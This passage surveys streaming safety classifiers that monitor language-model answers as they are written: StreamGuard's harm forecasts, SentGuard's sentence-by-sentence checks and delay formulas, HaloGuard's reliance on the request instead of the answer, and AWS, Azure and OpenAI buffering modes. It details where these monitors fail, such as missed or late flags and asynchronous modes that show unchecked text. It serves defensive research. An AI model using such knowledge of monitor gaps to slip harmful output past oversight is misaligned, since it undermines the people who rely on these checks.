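*Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) argues that a classifier can stop an answer before the harmful content begins. Its classifier, StreamGuard, estimates how harmful the rest of the answer is likely to be. For example, an answer that has just announced the first step in building a bomb contains no instructions yet, but almost any continuation will.

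To make the training targets, the researchers had four language models each write four continuations of a partial answer. Another classifier scored the 16 completed answers from 0 to 1, and the target was the average:

v = (1/16) · Σ score(text so far + continuation m)

If 12 of the completed answers score 1 and four score 0, v is 0.75. An opening such as "The" usually gets a low target, even when it comes from an answer that later became harmful, because most of its continuations are harmless.

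The Qwen team also used continuations, but treated a high forecast on harmless text as an error and added a judge to remove it, while Kavumba and colleagues treat it as useful information. Their approach makes sense if harm is nearly certain, but it can stop an answer that was about to turn into a refusal. StreamGuard's forecast also reflects the four models that wrote the continuations, not the model being guarded. If the guarded model had learned to break off or delete harmful text, as in the training methods described earlier, StreamGuard would probably overestimate the danger and stop some answers that the model would have corrected.

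The next table compares 8-billion-parameter classifiers. F1 is the average over six benchmarks of answers. The timing figures come from the 813 harmful answers, and "on time" means the classifier stopped the answer by the end of the sentence people had marked. The last column is the share of harmless answers to XSTest prompts that each classifier stopped. StreamGuard also waits for two consecutive flags.

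| Classifier | F1 | On time | Late | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, complete answers | 83.6 | – | – | – | – |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 80.4 | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard, average of 16 scores | 81.9 | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| StreamGuard, highest score | 79.0 | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| StreamGuard, lowest score | 80.9 | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

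When trained on the average of the 16 outcomes, StreamGuard missed fewer harmful answers than Qwen3Guard-Stream without causing more false alarms. Kavumba and colleagues also trained it on the worst or the best outcome instead (last two rows). Training on the worst made it stop sooner and raised false alarms by half. Training on the best made it stop later and slightly improved its accuracy on harmless answers.

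However, the timing test is little help in deciding how long a classifier should wait. In 91% of the 813 answers, the marked sentence is the first one. All of the answers are harmful, so a classifier that stopped every answer at the first token would always be on time. The test can detect a classifier that stops answers too late, but checking whether it stops them too early requires looking at its false alarms.

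### Checking a sentence at a time

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, argue that a single token gives a classifier too little information and that waiting until the end of the answer is too late. Their classifier checks the text at the end of each sentence. The software holds each sentence back until it passes, while the model writes the next one, so the user reads about one sentence behind the model.

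A "sentence" here is often only part of one, because the software cuts the text at commas as well as at full stops, question marks and exclamation marks. It can also cut a decimal number in two. The average piece is about 10 tokens long.

For each harmful answer in the training data, Yu and colleagues marked the first sentence with evidence of harm. They then trained SentGuard on complete answers and on partial answers that ended shortly before or after that point. On WildGuardTest, a benchmark that includes many jailbreak prompts, SentGuard caught 88.7% of harmful answers within two pieces, compared with 61.3% when trained only on complete answers.

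Across five benchmarks, SentGuard caught an average of 90.5% of harmful answers within two pieces and wrongly stopped 7.4% of harmless ones. Yu and colleagues built one of those benchmarks themselves. On the other four, SentGuard caught 90.7% on average with a false alarm rate of 8.1%, while Qwen3Guard-Stream caught 77.8% with a false alarm rate of 8.5%. But Yu and colleagues counted the pieces from the start of the answer rather than from where the harm began, so stopping an answer in the second piece counted as a success even if the harm began in the fifth.

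SentGuard's average F1 on complete answers was 88.7, against 88.5 for the full-answer version of Qwen3Guard. This shows that SentGuard is a good classifier, but the test doesn't measure how much accuracy it loses by deciding early, because it read each answer in full before deciding.

Yu and colleagues also give formulas for the delay. Let N be the number of tokens in the answer, M the number of pieces, D the time for one check and v the model's speed in tokens per second. If no check stops the answer, the total time is

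- N/v + D, with one check at the end
- N/v + M · D, if the model pauses for a check after each piece
- N/v + (M − 1) · max(0, D − N/(M · v)) + D, if the checks run in parallel with the writing

In the last formula, N/(M · v) is the time the model takes to write one piece. If a check is faster than that, it finishes before the next piece is ready and adds no delay. The final check always adds D, because the model has nothing left to write during that check.

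The average test answer had 160 tokens in 16 pieces, and each check took 36 milliseconds. At 50 tokens a second, the model writes each piece in 0.2 seconds and the whole answer in 3.2 seconds, so only the last of the parallel checks adds time. At 400 tokens a second, a piece takes 25 milliseconds, so each of the first 15 parallel checks adds 11 milliseconds, or 0.165 seconds in total.

The table also shows when the user first sees text. The software has to hold back the whole answer if there is only one check at the end, but it can show the first piece after 10/v + D with the other two methods.

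| Method | Finished, 50 tokens/s | First text, 50 tokens/s | Finished, 400 tokens/s | First text, 400 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check at the end | 3.236 s | 3.236 s | 0.436 s | 0.436 s |
| Parallel checks | 3.236 s | 0.236 s | 0.601 s | 0.061 s |
| Pausing after each piece | 3.776 s | 0.236 s | 0.976 s | 0.061 s |

At 50 tokens a second, parallel checks finish as soon as a single check at the end does, and the user starts reading three seconds earlier. The advantage grows with the length of the answer. If the answer were ten times as long, the user would wait about 32 seconds with a single check, but parallel checks would still show the first piece after 0.236 seconds.

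Parallel checks start to slow the model down above about 278 tokens a second, where a piece takes less than 36 milliseconds to write. GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro write far more slowly, at the 54 and 78 tokens a second given earlier. The formula assumes that all pieces are equally long. A very short one, such as "Yes," can take less time to write than to check, so real delays would be slightly longer.

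### When a classifier judges the request and ignores the answer

A classifier can also stop harmful answers early for the wrong reason. Lenin and colleagues first trained HaloGuard 2.0, which scores every token, on 478,532 answers, of which 144,721 were harmful. Only 2.2% of the harmful answers began with any safe text, and the rest were harmful from the first token. A classifier can do well on such data by checking whether the request looks harmful and ignoring the answer.

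To test this, they wrote two answers to each of 332 requests, one that turned harmful partway through and one that stayed safe. The classifier stopped only the harmful answer in 13.9% of the pairs, both answers in 45.8%, and neither in 40.4%. When it stopped a harmful answer, the median first flag came 40 tokens before the harmful content began.

Lenin and colleagues add that the classifier never stopped the safe answer in a pair while letting the harmful one through, and take this as a sign that it was judging the request. But a perfect classifier would never do that either. The classifier did separate some pairs, which it couldn't have done from the request alone, so it must have learned something from the answers. The other figures still show that the request had far too much influence.

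The results of Li and colleagues contain what looks like another case. Their dataset has these numbers of answers:

| | Harmful answers | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 12,677 | 6,091 |
| Harmless requests | 160 | 10,154 |

A rule that flagged every answer to a harmful request, without reading the answer, would score a macro F1 of 78.3 on this dataset. The 7-billion-parameter full-answer classifier scored 78.6 on unfinished answers. Its precision and recall for harmful answers, 67.9% and 98.4%, were also close to the rule's 67.5% and 98.8%. It may have been flagging nearly every answer to a harmful request before it had read enough to judge the answer. The streaming content monitor scored 97.5, which it couldn't have done without using the answers.

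To correct HaloGuard, Lenin and colleagues trained a copy of it on another 106,043 answers, about half of them harmful. Each safe answer had a harmful counterpart that responded to the same request in similar words and at similar length. Just over half of the harmful answers began with safe text, such as a warning or a refusal. The safe beginning and the harmful continuation were generated separately, so the researchers knew the exact onset. The loss was a weighted average over tokens,

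L = Σ w(t) · loss(t) / Σ w(t)

where w(t) was 3 for tokens within 16 of an onset partway through the answer and 1 for all others. The classifier therefore learned most from the text where its verdict should change.

Two earlier attempts show why the pairs had to match so closely. In one, the researchers labelled 19,033 borderline answers safe without adding harmful counterparts. False alarms halved, but recall fell by 17 percentage points because the classifier began to treat whole subjects as safe. In the other, the safe answers and the harmful ones came from different models. The classifier then separated 88% of the test pairs, up from 13.9%, but its F1 on ordinary benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. Lenin and colleagues think it had partly learned to recognise the models' writing styles.

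The copy trained on matched pairs did worse than the original on the benchmarks. In an early round, it had an average F1 of 69.1, compared with 72.8. It had learned to pay more attention to the answer, but its scores for safe and harmful answers were now closer together, so no single threshold separated them well. The researchers got a much better result by averaging the two models, weight by weight:

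released model = ½ · original + ½ · retrained copy

The released model had an F1 of 83.6. Across 12,347 test answers, its false alarms fell from 1,465 to 912. The model stops an answer if one token scores at least 97.5% or two consecutive tokens score at least 70%. The single-token rule lets it catch a harmful answer only one word long, which the two-token rule would miss.

HaloGuard's F1 of 83.6 equals that of Qwen3Guard's full-answer version and beats the 81.0 of the best Qwen3Guard-Stream model, although HaloGuard has only 0.8 billion parameters. But the comparison favours HaloGuard, because Lenin and colleagues used mistakes on these six benchmarks to decide what the second round of training should cover. They kept the benchmark answers out of the training data. They also chose the thresholds on half of each benchmark and tested them on the other half, which gave an F1 of 83.3. Neither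 precaution removes the advantage of choosing the training topics this way. HaloGuard also missed 30.1% of the harmful answers in WildGuardTest.

The benchmarks are noisy. When the researchers reviewed 3,107 errors by an intermediate version, they attributed 19.4% to wrong labels and 18.1% to disagreements about policy. A difference of a point or two in F1 between streaming classifiers therefore means little.

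A classifier can also have a high F1 but poor timing. In an earlier round, the retrained copy caught 72.6% of onsets partway through an answer, but its F1 was only 76.3. Averaging it with the original raised F1 to 81.0 but cut the share of onsets caught to 47.6%. Lenin and colleagues suggest giving the copy more weight if catching harm early matters more than overall accuracy. A provider that already screens requests has good reason to give it more weight, because it needs the output classifier most for answers that begin harmlessly.

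Lenin and colleagues report that HaloGuard takes 0.37 milliseconds per token when it checks 64 answers at once. That figure is the time for one round of checks, 23.7 milliseconds, divided by the 64 answers. A full round takes slightly longer than the 20 milliseconds that a model writing 50 tokens a second spends on each token. To keep up with a faster model, HaloGuard would have to read several tokens per round, and its verdicts would arrive a little later.

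### Holding text back or showing it at once

Waiting exposes the user to harm only if the software shows the text in the meantime. As with resets, a provider can prevent this by holding back the latest text. Lenin and colleagues recommend a short buffer for the most severe risks.

Cloud providers let customers choose whether to wait for a scan before sending text to users. By default, Amazon's Bedrock service holds back each chunk of an answer until its filters have scanned it, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. In "asynchronous" mode, it sends chunks immediately, scans them in the background and blocks the rest of the answer if it finds a problem. AWS warns that users may see inappropriate content before the scan finishes. This mode also can't mask sensitive information, presumably because masking has to happen before anyone reads the text.

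For agents, AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default of one check every 50 characters. That is about 12 tokens, at roughly four characters per token, which is close to the average length of SentGuard's pieces. Customers can choose a longer interval.

Microsoft offers much the same choice for OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes a default that checks text in chunks before showing it, which Microsoft recommends for uses such as customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries. The asynchronous option shows each token immediately and suits internal tools or creative writing, as long as the customer's own software can remove text that the user has already seen.

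With the asynchronous option, Microsoft guarantees a warning within about 1,000 characters of the violation, which is roughly 250 tokens, or five seconds of text at 50 tokens a second. With that delay, it hardly matters whether the classifier waits for one flag, two flags or the end of a sentence. Microsoft also warns that its promise to protect customers against copyright claims may not apply to copyrighted material that is flagged only after it has been shown.

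OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* describes a more cautious default in Guardrails, the company's toolkit for developers, where every check has to finish before the user sees any of the answer. The alternative, which OpenAI labels "Fast but Less Safe", streams the answer immediately. For a long answer, SentGuard's parallel checks are better than either option because a user could start reading almost at once without seeing any unchecked text.
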